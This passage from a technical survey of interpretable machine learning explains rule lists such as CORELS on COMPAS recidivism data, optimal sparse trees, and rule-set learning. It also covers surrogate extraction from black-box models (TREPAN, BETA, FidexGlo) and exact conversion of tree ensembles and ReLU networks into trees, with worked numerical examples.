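In the other three runs, the list had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Across the ten tests, the lists averaged 66.5% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Results varied by almost two percentage points from test to test, so the lists and COMPAS are effectively tied. An even simpler list, which does not use sex, predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was also comparable to that of COMPAS.

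This is good evidence that the 130-odd items behind COMPAS add little to this yes-or-no prediction, but weaker evidence about COMPAS as courts use it. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the comparison counts every score of 5 or more as a "yes", so it treats a 5 and a 10 the same. CORELS also learned from people in the same county and years as those in the test, while experts designed COMPAS without fitting it to these records. Neither predicts well. About 46% of the people faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54% of the time.

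The list also helps clarify the dispute about race. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicts a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In a separate run, Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use conditions that mentioned race, but none of the best lists included them. They point out that Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. The list may still be unfair, as Angelino and colleagues acknowledge, but its rules are visible, so someone who objects to the unequal error rates can argue about whether courts should count age and past offences in this way.

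### Building rule sets by column generation

CORELS requires its candidate conditions in advance. Dash and colleagues avoid this for rule sets by using column generation, a technique for optimisation problems with too many options to list. It alternates between choosing rules from a small pool and searching for a new rule that would improve the choice.

Suppose a bank wants rules for approving applicants who will repay. Dash and colleagues limit the total complexity of the rule set and minimise a count of errors. An applicant who would repay but whom no rule approves counts as one error. An applicant who would default counts once for every rule that approves them, because the bank would have to remove all of those rules to correct the mistake.

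Choosing whole rules from even a moderate pool is slow. The algorithm therefore first solves a linear program, an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of a rule, such as half of one rule and half of another. The solution also gives a value for each repayer, which is roughly how much the error count would fall if the bank no longer had to cover that person. Another value, p, is roughly how much the count would fall if the complexity limit rose by one.

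A second problem, called the pricing problem, uses these prices to look for a rule outside the pool that makes the following as small as possible:

defaulters approved + p × (1 + number of conditions) − total price of the repayers approved.

Suppose p is 0.5 and a rule with two conditions approves 3 defaulters and 10 repayers, where each repayer has a dual value of 0.8. The result is 3 + 1.5 − 8 = −3.5. Because this is negative, the rule could reduce the error count, so the algorithm adds it to the pool and solves the linear program again. If the rule approved only 5 of those repayers, the result would be 3 + 1.5 − 4 = 0.5, and the rule would stay out. When no rule has a negative result, the algorithm returns to whole rules and picks the best set from the pool.

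The linear program also limits how far the final rule set can be from the best one. Because it can use fractions of rules, its final error count is never higher than that of the best set of whole rules. If it ends at 41.3, every set of whole rules has a count of at least 42, so a set with a count of 45 has at most 3 more errors than the best. The best set might still include a rule that never entered the pool. A more thorough search could find such rules, but Lawless and colleagues expect it to take too long in practice.

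Dash and colleagues could run the full method on datasets with up to a couple of thousand records and a few hundred yes-or-no features. For larger datasets, they set time limits, searched random samples of the data and switched to a faster search over rules of at most five conditions, so they lost the guarantee.

On 15 datasets, the accuracy of column generation was never more than one percentage point below that of RIPPER, a 1995 rule learner that aims for maximum accuracy, and column generation often needed a much smaller rule set. On a bank's marketing data, both reached about 90% accuracy, with an average complexity of 9.9 for column generation and 56.4 for RIPPER.

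One of the 15 tasks was to decide whether the first player had won a finished game of tic-tac-toe. Column generation classified every game correctly with a complexity of 32, which is what eight rules of three conditions add up to, one for each way of getting three in a row. CART, a greedy tree learner from 1984, reached 90.1% with a complexity of about 67. Few real problems have such a simple solution. On census data about income, the most accurate rule sets from column generation were much longer, with an average complexity of 88.

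*Rule Generation for Classification* (Lumadjeng, Röber and colleagues, 2021) keeps the weight that the linear program gives each rule instead of converting it to a yes-or-no choice. The rules that apply to a record then take a weighted vote. To find new rules, the method trains an ordinary decision tree on records weighted by the linear program's dual values, and takes rules from its leaves. This is fast and works with more than two classes, but as with RuleFit, no single rule decides the outcome.

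### Exact search for sparse trees

A tree can branch on both sides of every question, so there are far more trees than rule lists of the same depth. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach of CORELS to trees with an algorithm called GOSDT, which minimises the share of examples misclassified plus λ times the number of leaves.

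GOSDT splits the problem into smaller ones. Each subproblem is a group of records, and the task is to find the best subtree for that group. The algorithm keeps two numbers for each group:

- The upper bound is the score of the best subtree found so far. At the start, this is a single leaf that predicts the majority label.
- The lower bound is a score that no subtree can beat. At the start, this is λ plus the unavoidable errors on records with identical features and different labels.

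Suppose a group contains 200 of a bank's 1,000 applicants, 60 of the 200 defaulted, and λ is 0.01. A single leaf that approves everyone in the group has a score of 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07. If a question about debts would split the group into two smaller groups whose lower bounds add up to 0.08, GOSDT can reject that question without working out either subtree. Each time the bounds for a small group improve, the algorithm updates the bounds for the larger groups that contain it. The search ends when the lower and upper bounds for the full dataset meet.

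GOSDT identifies a subproblem by the records in it, regardless of which questions led there. If "under 21" and "no credit history" pick out the same applicants, the algorithm finds the best subtree for them only once. This helps most with continuous features, where neighbouring cut-offs such as "income below 30,000" and "income below 30,100" produce nearly the same groups, so the algorithm can reuse much of its work.

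If the builder stops the search early, GOSDT reports the optimality gap, which is the remaining distance between the bounds. If the current tree scores 0.142 and the lower bound is 0.135, no other tree can improve the score by more than 0.007. A greedy learner does not provide this figure. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, shows two trees for Monk 2, a standard test dataset. CART's tree has 16 leaves, while GOSDT's, which gives the best balance of accuracy and size, has nine.

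GOSDT can also optimise measures other than accuracy, which is useful when one class is rare. In a large set of New York police stops that Angelino and colleagues used, officers found a weapon in about 3.3% of cases, so a classifier that always predicts "no weapon" is almost 97% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, is only 50%.

The number of features limits exact search more than the number of records does. Lin and colleagues report that GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of records but works best with a small or medium number of features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* puts the general limit in 2021 for finding an optimal tree within about ten minutes at thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no features.

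*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT by first fitting an ensemble of trees and using it to make guesses that narrow the search. The ensemble is a black box, but it is used only to build the final tree, so nobody has to explain it afterwards. In a test on the COMPAS and FICO data, with an ensemble of 40 one-question trees, this version of GOSDT was about as accurate on new records as a commercial program for optimal trees and generally reached the same accuracy sooner. However, a wrong guess can exclude the best tree, which weakens GOSDT's guarantee of finding it.

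### A network that turns into a rule set

*Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* replaces this kind of search with ordinary network training. It uses a two-layer network, DR-Net, in which each first-layer unit becomes one rule and the output unit joins the rules with "or".

All inputs are 0 or 1. For inputs x and weights w, a unit in the first layer computes

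w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d − (sum of the positive weights) + 1,

and switches on only if the result is exactly 1. Suppose the weights are 2 for "low debts", −1.5 for "missed payment" and 0 for "five years in the job". An applicant with low debts and no missed payment gets 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, and the unit switches on. A missed payment lowers the result to −0.5, and high debts without a missed payment give −1, so in both cases the unit stays off. The unit is therefore the rule "low debts and no missed payment". Positive weights require a feature, negative weights forbid it, and features with zero weight do not appear in the rule.

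The output unit has a weight of 0 or 1 for each rule. It counts the active rules with weight 1, subtracts 0.5, and predicts the positive class if the result is above zero, so one such rule is enough.

There are two obstacles to training such a network. The usual method changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, but a unit that is either on or off doesn't respond to most slight changes. DR-Net handles this with a common workaround, which treats the switch during weight updates as if its output changed gradually. Training also rarely produces weights of exactly zero, so every rule would mention almost every feature. DR-Net therefore attaches an on-off mask to each weight and learns the probability that the mask is on. For a network with m possible rules, the penalty is

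(expected number of rules + expected number of conditions in those rules) / m,

multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much the builder cares about short rules. This is the complexity measure of Dash and colleagues in a form that training can reduce gradually. The conditions of a rule count only as far as the output unit is likely to use that rule, so when a rule drops out, all its conditions drop out of the penalty with it. This is structured sparsity with rules as the groups.

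DR-Net needs no list of candidate rules, and it can use the same software and hardware as any other neural network. It handles negative conditions through its weights, so "missed payment" and "no missed payment" do not have to be separate inputs. Unlike the exact methods, it gives no lower bound, so if a trained DR-Net predicts badly, its builder cannot tell whether a better short rule set exists, just as with a greedy tree.

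### Meaningful features and cut-off points

CORELS, column generation, GOSDT and DR-Net all need yes-or-no features, so each numeric feature has to become a set of questions such as "is the applicant under 25?". Lin and colleagues allow a cut-off between every two neighbouring values in the data. This loses no information, but a single feature with 1,000 different values adds 999 questions, which makes the search much slower. Dash and colleagues use only the nine cut-offs that divide the records into ten equal parts.

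Limiting where a tree can split the data can rule out the most accurate tree. Two earlier tree methods allowed a cut-off only between neighbouring records with different labels, since separating records with the same label seems pointless. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset with two features where this restriction lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. The best tree needed a cut-off between two records with the same label, because that cut-off became useful in combination with the other feature.

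Cut-offs also affect individual people. For the recidivism lists, Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's three age groups with five narrower ones. The resulting list classifies a 20-year-old man with no prior offences as likely to face a new charge, but not once he turns 21. The proof of optimality shows only that no other list built from the same candidate conditions, none of which combined more than two features, scores better on the training data, so it doesn't justify that boundary.

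The features must also mean something to the reader, so pixels are as unsuitable here as they were for LassoNet. For images, Rudin suggests a readable network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on, although they are harder to train.

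Preparing features takes experts and time, and Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts who can build interpretable models. Companies that sell predictions have little reason to hire such analysts, since customers would not keep paying for a rule list they could copy onto a card. She considers the extra work worthwhile when a mistake could keep someone in prison, but she thinks only policy can overcome the commercial obstacle.

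## Extracting rules by querying a trained model

An organisation may have an accurate black-box model but nobody who can build a readable replacement. It can keep the model and have an analyst fit a surrogate, usually a short decision tree or a set of rules, to the model's predictions.

### The case for keeping the black box

The main attraction is that decisions need not get worse, because the bank still decides with its most accurate model and people use the tree only to inspect it. The analyst needs only the model's outputs, so the same program can describe a neural network, a random forest or a vendor's secret formula, provided the vendor lets the analyst run it often enough. A single description of the whole model also saves work. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) points out that someone who relies on local explanations has to check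 each prediction separately, while a global explanation lets them look for faults in the whole model at once.

Querying also removes ordinary training's limit on the number of labeled examples. A bank with 1,000 past applications has to wait years to learn whether new borrowers repay, but it can use its black-box model to label as many invented applicants as it likes.

Rudin's objection that surrogates are wrong for some inputs is serious if a clerk reads the surrogate's reason to a refused applicant. It matters less to an analyst looking for faults, who can check each suspicion against the model itself. If the tree suggests that the model penalises people for changing jobs, the analyst can alter only the job changes on a few thousand applications and see whether the model's decisions change.

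### TREPAN

An early method of this kind, TREPAN, comes from Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Many rule extractors of the time needed a special kind of network or read its internal units, but TREPAN only asks the network for answers. It works like this:

1. Run the training records through the network and replace their true labels with the network's answers.
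2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf where a split could raise fidelity the most.
4. Invent records that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 records to work with, and label them with the network.
5. Split the leaf with the question that best separates the labels, and go back to step 3.
6. Stop splitting a branch when the network gives nearly all its records the same answer, and stop altogether at 15 questions.

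In step 3, TREPAN scores each leaf by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that 10% of applicants reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05 and comes before a leaf that 40% reach, with 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04.

Ordinary tree learners have fewer records to learn from as the tree gets deeper. Step 4 deals with this weakness, since TREPAN can always generate more records.

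A single question in TREPAN's tree can also combine several conditions, such as "does the applicant have at least two of these: low debts, no missed payments, five years in the job?" An ordinary tree needs five questions to express the same thing.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard greedy tree learner that they trained on the true labels:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
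|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN learned from the network's answers, some of which were wrong, yet its trees predicted the true labels better than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The invented records probably explain much of this gain, which was largest on heart disease, with 303 patients, and smallest on protein-coding DNA, with 20,000 examples. Another learner that used the same kind of combined questions but no invented records reached only 74.6% on heart disease, so the form of the questions can't explain the whole gain.

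TREPAN's trees were small, but counting questions understates their size because one question could contain several conditions. On protein-coding DNA, C4.5's trees had 155 questions on average and TREPAN's had 10, with 36 conditions in total. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees had fewer questions than C4.5's but more conditions. Fidelity varied between tasks, and on promoters the tree disagreed with the network in one case out of seven. These networks had at most 40 hidden units, so the results are little evidence of how well 15 questions could describe a modern network.

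TREPAN draws each feature's value independently, except that the values must satisfy the conditions on the path through the tree. It may therefore generate a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job, and waste queries to the trained model on applicants who could not exist.

### Sampling the inputs that reach a leaf

Bastani and colleagues generate more realistic inputs. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, modeling the population as overlapping clusters. Cluster j makes up a share φ_j of the population and has a mean μ_ji and a standard deviation σ_ji for each feature i. Features vary independently within a cluster, but differences between clusters can capture broad patterns, such as older applicants having held their jobs longer.

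The tree starts as a single leaf and grows one split at a time. To split a leaf, the algorithm first combines the conditions on its path into one allowed range for each feature, from s_i to t_i. It then chooses a cluster with probability proportional to

φ_j × ∏ᵢ [Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and ∏ᵢ means that the brackets for all the features are multiplied together. The product is the share of the cluster that falls inside the allowed ranges. Finally, the algorithm draws each feature from the chosen cluster's bell curve, restricted to the allowed range.

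Suppose 70% of a bank's applicants belong to a cluster with a mean age of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, and 30% to a cluster with a mean age of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A leaf accepts only people over 40. About 0.1% of the younger cluster and 84% of the older one qualify, so the two clusters get weights of about 0.001 and 0.252. Every draw reaches the leaf, and with these weights more than 99% of the draws come from the older cluster.

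Born-again trees, an older method that Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996, draw inputs from the whole population and discard those that don't reach a given leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches a deep leaf, the method needs about a million draws to get 1,000 useful inputs.

The algorithm labels the new inputs with the black box and looks for the best split. It measures how mixed a leaf is by

(share of all inputs that reach the leaf) × (1 − sum of the squared class shares),

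and chooses the feature and cut-off that reduce this number the most. Suppose 20% of applicants reach a leaf and the black box refuses half of them. The leaf scores 0.2 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0.1. A question about debts divides it into two equal leaves, with 90% refusals in one and 10% in the other. Each new leaf scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.81 − 0.01) = 0.018, so the split lowers the total from 0.1 to 0.036. The algorithm splits whichever leaf offers the largest reduction, and repeats this until the tree reaches a chosen size or no split helps.

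Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the extracted tree gets arbitrarily close to the one this greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree may still match the black box poorly, and a better tree of the same size may exist.

### Fidelity and stability

To test the method, Bastani and colleagues compared it with CART trees. They report fidelity as an F1 score, which treats the black box's answers as correct. For two classes it is

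F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

If the black box rejects 50 applicants and the tree rejects 50, with 45 in common, F1 is 90 / (90 + 5 + 5) = 0.9. F1 does not count applicants whom both approve, so these figures are not comparable with TREPAN's percentages.

| Black box | Extracted tree | CART tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
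| Dermatology, random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology, neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer, random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer, neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The extracted trees did better in all six cases, and in six others that involved predicting numbers or controlling a machine. Most of the gaps in the table are small. The largest is for the prostate cancer forest. That dataset has only 97 patients, so invented inputs should help most there, but the gap for the neural network trained on the same patients is only 0.022.

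A small gap in fidelity can matter a great deal. In a companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani and colleagues extract a decision tree from a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The extracted tree chose the same move as the program 86.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a CART tree. When each balanced the pole itself, the program earned a reward of 200, the extracted tree 190, and the CART tree 35.6. Mistakes build up in this task, unlike in separate loan decisions, but the example shows that fidelity does not measure how much the disagreements matter.

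An analyst would also like to get the same tree twice. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one random forest, which predicts diabetes risk, and counted how often two trees had the same feature and cut-off at the same position. With 20,000 samples, the share was 0.67 for their method and 0.25 for born-again trees. With 2,000 samples it was 0.52 and 0.22. Their method is much more stable, but a third of the questions still changed from one extraction to the next, so an analyst should not make too much of a single question. (Two trees can ask different questions and still give similar answers.)

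The diabetes forest was itself a poor classifier, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the patients' true outcomes. About 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, so a model that labelled everyone high-risk would score about 0.21. A poor model is still a fair test for an extraction method, since the tree only has to match the model, and finding out why a model fails is a good reason to extract a tree. But a hospital would lose little accuracy by giving up this forest, and a doctor could not use the tree as a guide to diabetes.

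### Faults that extracted trees exposed

Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree predicted a low risk for those who had also had certain other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician told Bastani and colleagues that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that such patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to lower their risk. The data fit this explanation: in this group, patients with no earlier visits had a higher risk than patients with one. If a hospital used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it would withdraw care from people whose risk may be low only because they received it.

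Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was in the forest as well as the tree. Ranking features by overall influence would not have revealed it, since none of these diagnoses was among the forest's top 40 features. Abdominal pain, for instance, had a very slight positive correlation with high risk among all patients (0.008) but a negative one (−0.098) among older patients with high cholesterol.

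The companion paper tests extraction on models with a known fault. Bastani and colleagues trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately left in a feature that reveals the answer, the time until the cancer returned. They extracted a tree of only seven nodes from each of ten forests. The faulty feature appeared in all ten trees and was the first split in six.

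Weaker effects are less likely to appear in an extracted tree. Of ten trees extracted from forests that predict students' grades on a 20-point scale, seven included gender. In the forests that produced those seven trees, the average prediction for male students was 0.31 to 0.70 points higher than for female students. In the other three forests, the difference was 0.11 to 0.32 points. A feature that appears in a short tree is therefore worth investigating, but the model may also use features that do not appear there.

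### Two-level decision sets

A tree has a fixed first question, which may have nothing to do with what the analyst wants to know. Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, instead present a method called BETA, which groups rules by the kind of person they apply to. A description of the bank's model might look like this:

- If the applicant is under 30:
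  - If there is a missed payment, refuse.
  - If there is no missed payment and debts are low, approve.
- If the applicant is 30 or over:
  - If debts are high and the job is new, refuse.
  - If debts are low, approve.

The outer conditions define neighbourhoods, and the inner rules describe the model within each one. The analyst can choose the features for the outer conditions. For example, a doctor who wants to know how a model classifies smokers can ask for neighbourhoods based on smoking and exercise.

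BETA builds its rules from candidate conditions that occur often in the data. It gives higher scores to rule sets that agree with the black box, cover many records, have few conditions, and rarely apply two rules to the same record. It also favours sets whose outer conditions and inner rules use different features. The analyst sets limits on the number of rules, their length and the number of neighbourhoods. Records that no rule covers get the black box's most common answer for those records. If two rules apply, BETA uses the one that agrees with the black box more often.

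Finding the best set of rules is too hard in general, so BETA uses a search that guarantees roughly a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is very weak because an empty set of rules already gets the maximum score for everything except coverage, so the evidence for BETA has to come from experiments.

Lakkaraju and Caruana tested BETA on a five-layer neural network that predicts depression from the records of about 33,000 people. BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of people with only five neighbourhoods, while a method that combined local LIME explanations needed about 20 to do as well. BETA's rules covered 95% to 98% of people and rarely overlapped. But they needed about ten conditions each to reach 85% agreement, and other rule learners needed at least 20.

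Rule sets of this kind may also scale poorly to data with many features. Bastani and colleagues could not run an earlier, single-level version on their diabetes dataset, probably because the dataset had hundreds of features.

### FidexGlo and the number of rules

If fidelity matters more than length, an analyst can keep adding rules. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) starts from local explanations. Its algorithm builds a rule for each training record by repeatedly adding the condition that most improves agreement with the model on the records the rule covers. It stops when agreement reaches 100% or, in the paper's tests, after 20 steps. It then ranks the rules by how many records they cover and works down the ranking until the chosen rules cover every training record.

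FidexGlo requires both the model's answers and every cut-off at which an answer could change. In a tree ensemble, these are the cut-offs in the trees. For a neural network, Bologna and colleagues add a layer after the input to round each feature to a fixed number of levels. FidexGlo therefore can't extract rules from an existing network that lacks such a layer unless someone modifies the network first.

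| Task and model | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ensemble of small networks | 14 | 2.2 | 99.4% |
| Breast cancer, random forest | 29 | 2.7 | 99.3% |
| Cracks in buildings, image network | 1,104 | 14.2 | 99.3% |
| Handwritten digits, image network | 6,082 | 5.5 | 96.4% |
| Happy or unhappy faces, image network | 6,765 | 4.4 | 93.1% |

Fourteen short rules describe the breast cancer model very well, with 99.4% fidelity, but a person can't read the thousands of rules for images. For faces, there is roughly one rule for every four training photographs, and its conditions concern the brightness of single pixels. Bologna and colleagues make individual rules easier to understand by averaging the images that each one covers. In one average, the conditions of a rule for "happy" fell on the teeth and the corner of the mouth. They admit that reading thousands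 of rules takes a long time. Extracting the rules can also be slow, and in one example they give, it took about 13 hours on 128 processors.

When a record activates rules for different classes, FidexGlo uses the model's prediction to discard the rules that disagree with it. This probably raises the measured fidelity, and it means the rules cannot always give a prediction without the model.

An image network can be described more briefly, but with much lower fidelity. In *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, Parise and Mac Namee (2025) studied a network that compares parts of images, the type Rudin recommends. Their method does more than query the model, because it uses the comparisons made inside the network. It produced 71 rules of about 2.4 conditions each to describe how the network distinguishes ten kinds of birds, but the rules matched the network on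 only 70% of the test images.

### Converting a tree ensemble exactly

A single decision tree can match a tree ensemble on every possible input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to find the smallest such tree for an ensemble whose trees vote. The name comes from the 1996 method, which only approximates the ensemble.

An exact match is possible because the trees only compare features with cut-offs. The cut-offs from all the trees divide the possible inputs into boxes, called cells, and the ensemble gives the same answer everywhere inside a cell. With three cut-offs for income and four for age, there are 4 × 5 = 20 cells. The algorithm only has to find a tree that matches the ensemble's answer in each cell.

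It does this by working out the depth of the best tree for every block of neighbouring cells. If all the cells in a block have the same answer, the depth is 0. Otherwise, the algorithm tries each cut-off that divides the block in two, and the depth is

1 + the larger of the depths of the two parts,

for whichever cut-off makes this smallest. It stores the result for each block, so it never has to solve the same block twice, and it uses bounds to skip cut-offs that cannot help. The same approach can minimise the number of leaves instead.

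Suppose an ensemble has three trees with one question each, about low debts, missed payments and years in the job, and approves an applicant if at least two of them vote to approve. This is the combined question from the TREPAN example, and the smallest ordinary tree for it has five questions and a depth of 3. Vidal and colleagues prove that the single tree never has to be deeper than the sum of the original trees' depths, which here is 1 + 1 + 1. Attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to each new leaf, gives a tree of that depth. For 100 trees of depth 3, the limit is 300, but Vidal and colleagues report that the depth is usually well below the limit in real cases.

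The number of cells also grows quickly. Ten features with nine cut-offs each give ten billion cells. Finding the smallest tree that matches an ensemble everywhere is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard. Vidal and colleagues still found the smallest tree for many datasets of practical interest. They do not expect exact conversion to work for neural networks, which are far less regular.

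An analyst can shorten the result further by pruning it. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that pruning made the trees for the six problems Vidal and colleagues studied much simpler, with no apparent loss in the quality of their predictions. But the unpruned tree was already the smallest that exactly reproduces the ensemble, so any tree that is smaller by the same measure must differ from the ensemble on some inputs.

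Exact conversion removes Rudin's objection about wrong explanations, but the bank then no longer needs the ensemble. People can read the resulting tree only if it is small enough. When a tree is too large to read, *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets people query it about incomplete cases. An applicant could ask which levels of debt would lead to approval for someone with a missed payment, without filling in the rest of the form. The answers are always correct for the tree, but State and colleagues note that the answers hold for a black box only if the tree matches it closely enough, which an exact conversion guarantees and an 85% match does not.

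## Extracting rules from a network's internal units

An analyst who has a network's weights can extract rules from its individual units and combine them into a description of the whole network. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first extraction method to 1988 and reviews 81 methods, many of which work unit by unit.

### Reading a single unit

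Suppose a bank's network contains a unit with three inputs, each of which is 1 or 0:

- a: no missed payment (weight 4)
- b: low debts (weight 3)
- c: five years in the job (weight 2)

The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that equal 1 and fires if the total is above 5. No input is enough on its own. Together, a and b give 7, and a and c give 6, but b and c give exactly 5, so they don't make the unit fire. The minimal sufficient sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. If both inputs in either set equal 1, the unit fires whatever the third input is, but one of them alone doesn't guarantee this. The unit's rule is "a and (b or c)", the same loan policy as in the earlier rule set.

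Negative weights make the rule longer. If the unit also has an input d, "recent bankruptcy", with weight −2, then a and b no longer guarantee a total above 5, because a bankruptcy would lower their total from 7 to 5. The unit now fires for "a, b and not d", for "a, c and not d", and for "a, b and c", where the total is at least 7 even with a bankruptcy.

A simple algorithm finds such sets by testing single inputs, then pairs, then triples, and so on. But n inputs have 2^n subsets, which is about a million for 20 inputs and a trillion for 40. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe two common shortcuts, both of which can miss rules: limiting the number of conditions in a rule, and testing only combinations that occur in the data.

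A complete search can return too many rules to read. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs with a weight of 1 each and fires when their weighted sum exceeds 9.5. Any ten active inputs are enough, so there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets. The M-of-N rule "at least 10 of these 20" replaces them all. TREPAN's combined questions have the same form. The rule for the bank's first unit becomes "a, and at least 1 of b and c".

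M-of-N rules work best when the weights are nearly equal, but rounding the weights to make them equal can introduce errors. If ten of the 20 inputs had weights of 0.9 before rounding, turning on only those ten would give a total of 9, and the unit would stay off even though the rule predicts that it fires.

### Combining rules layer by layer

To describe the whole network, the analyst replaces each hidden unit in the output's rule with that unit's own rule. Suppose one hidden unit fires for "a and (b or c)", another fires for "c and e", and the output unit fires if the first is on and the second is off. Substitution gives

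a and (b or c) and not (c and e).

There are two ways to satisfy "b or c" and two ways to make "c and e" false, so expanding the expression gives four rules. One requires c to be both true and false, and another is redundant, which leaves "a, b and not c" and "a, c and not e". The number of combinations multiplies with each hidden unit, so five hidden units with four options each give 4^5 = 1,024 combinations to check.

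This substitution also assumes that hidden units are either on or off, while most real units produce a range of values. A method called CRED handles this by first fitting a decision tree that predicts the output from the hidden units, with conditions such as "the first unit is above 0.6". It then fits further trees that predict from the inputs when each condition holds, and merges the resulting rules. DeepRED extends this to networks with many layers, and REM-D merges the rules as it produces them. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, the running time of both can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and a later method, ECLAIRE, was designed to overcome this. These trees only approximate the units, so each layer can add errors.

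### Exact conversion of ReLU networks

Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, in which case the unit is "on", or outputs 0 otherwise. Once an analyst knows which units are on, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition, so the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) uses this to convert a ReLU network into a decision tree that gives the same answer for every input.

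Consider a network that detects whether exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and the output is h₁ + h₂. The tree asks whether each unit is on:

- Is x₁ − x₂ above 0?
  - Yes: is x₂ − x₁ above 0?
    - Yes: impossible, so remove this branch.
    - No: the output is x₁ − x₂.
  - No: is x₂ − x₁ above 0?
    - Yes: the output is x₂ − x₁.
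    - No: the output is 0.

Unlike the exact conversion of tree ensembles, this one allows each question to combine several features.

The tree can double in size with every hidden unit. Nguyen and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of five units each, which allow up to 2^10 = 1,024 on-off patterns. Many of these patterns are impossible, and pruning also shortens the trees. On data about forged banknotes, the exact trees had 46 rules on average, while an ordinary tree fitted to the network's predictions had 12 rules and 98.9% fidelity. On artificial data with a curved boundary between the classes, the exact tree had 13 rules and the ordinary tree had 39, because an ordinary tree needs many small steps to follow a slanted or curved line.

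An exact tree is harder to read than its number of rules suggests. In a network of this size, a path can contain ten questions, and each question can involve every feature. With 30 features, a single rule can therefore have 300 coefficients, while the whole network, with one output, has only 180 weights (30 × 5 + 5 × 5 + 5).

Nguyen and colleagues also propose a compromise, Extended C-Net, which fits an ordinary decision tree to the last hidden layer and traces its conditions back to the inputs. On the banknote data, it produced about four rules with 99.8% fidelity, but the conditions are still weighted sums of features.

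### Global rules for graph networks

Exact analysis is much easier for a network without hidden units that switch on and off. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, study a simplified graph network of this kind. One of their datasets, Cora, contains 2,708 documents joined by citations, and the network assigns each document to one of seven classes. It does this by combining the words in the document with those in documents up to two citations away. The score of class c for document v is

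the sum of A_vu × Θ_jc × X_uj over all nearby documents u and words j,

where A_vu is how strongly document u influences v, Θ_jc is the weight of word j for class c, and X_uj is 1 if u contains the word and 0 otherwise. The class with the highest score wins. Each word in each nearby document adds a fixed amount to the lead of the winning class over a rival, just as each input adds a fixed weight in a threshold unit.

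Cavalcante and Rocha need only one minimal sufficient set per document, which avoids the exponential search. They start with all the words present and try to remove them one at a time. They can remove a word if the predicted class would still win in the worst case, where removed words count only when they favour a rival. For the bank's first unit with all three inputs on, the procedure cannot remove a, because b and c give only 5. It then removes b, because a and c give 6, and must keep c. If it had tried c before b, it would have ended with {a, b}, so each set is one valid reason among possibly many.

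The guarantee is exact but covers only deletions. Removing any of the other words cannot change the prediction, but adding a new word might. The sets can also be long. On Cora, the median set has 32 document-word pairs, and the largest has 2,426.

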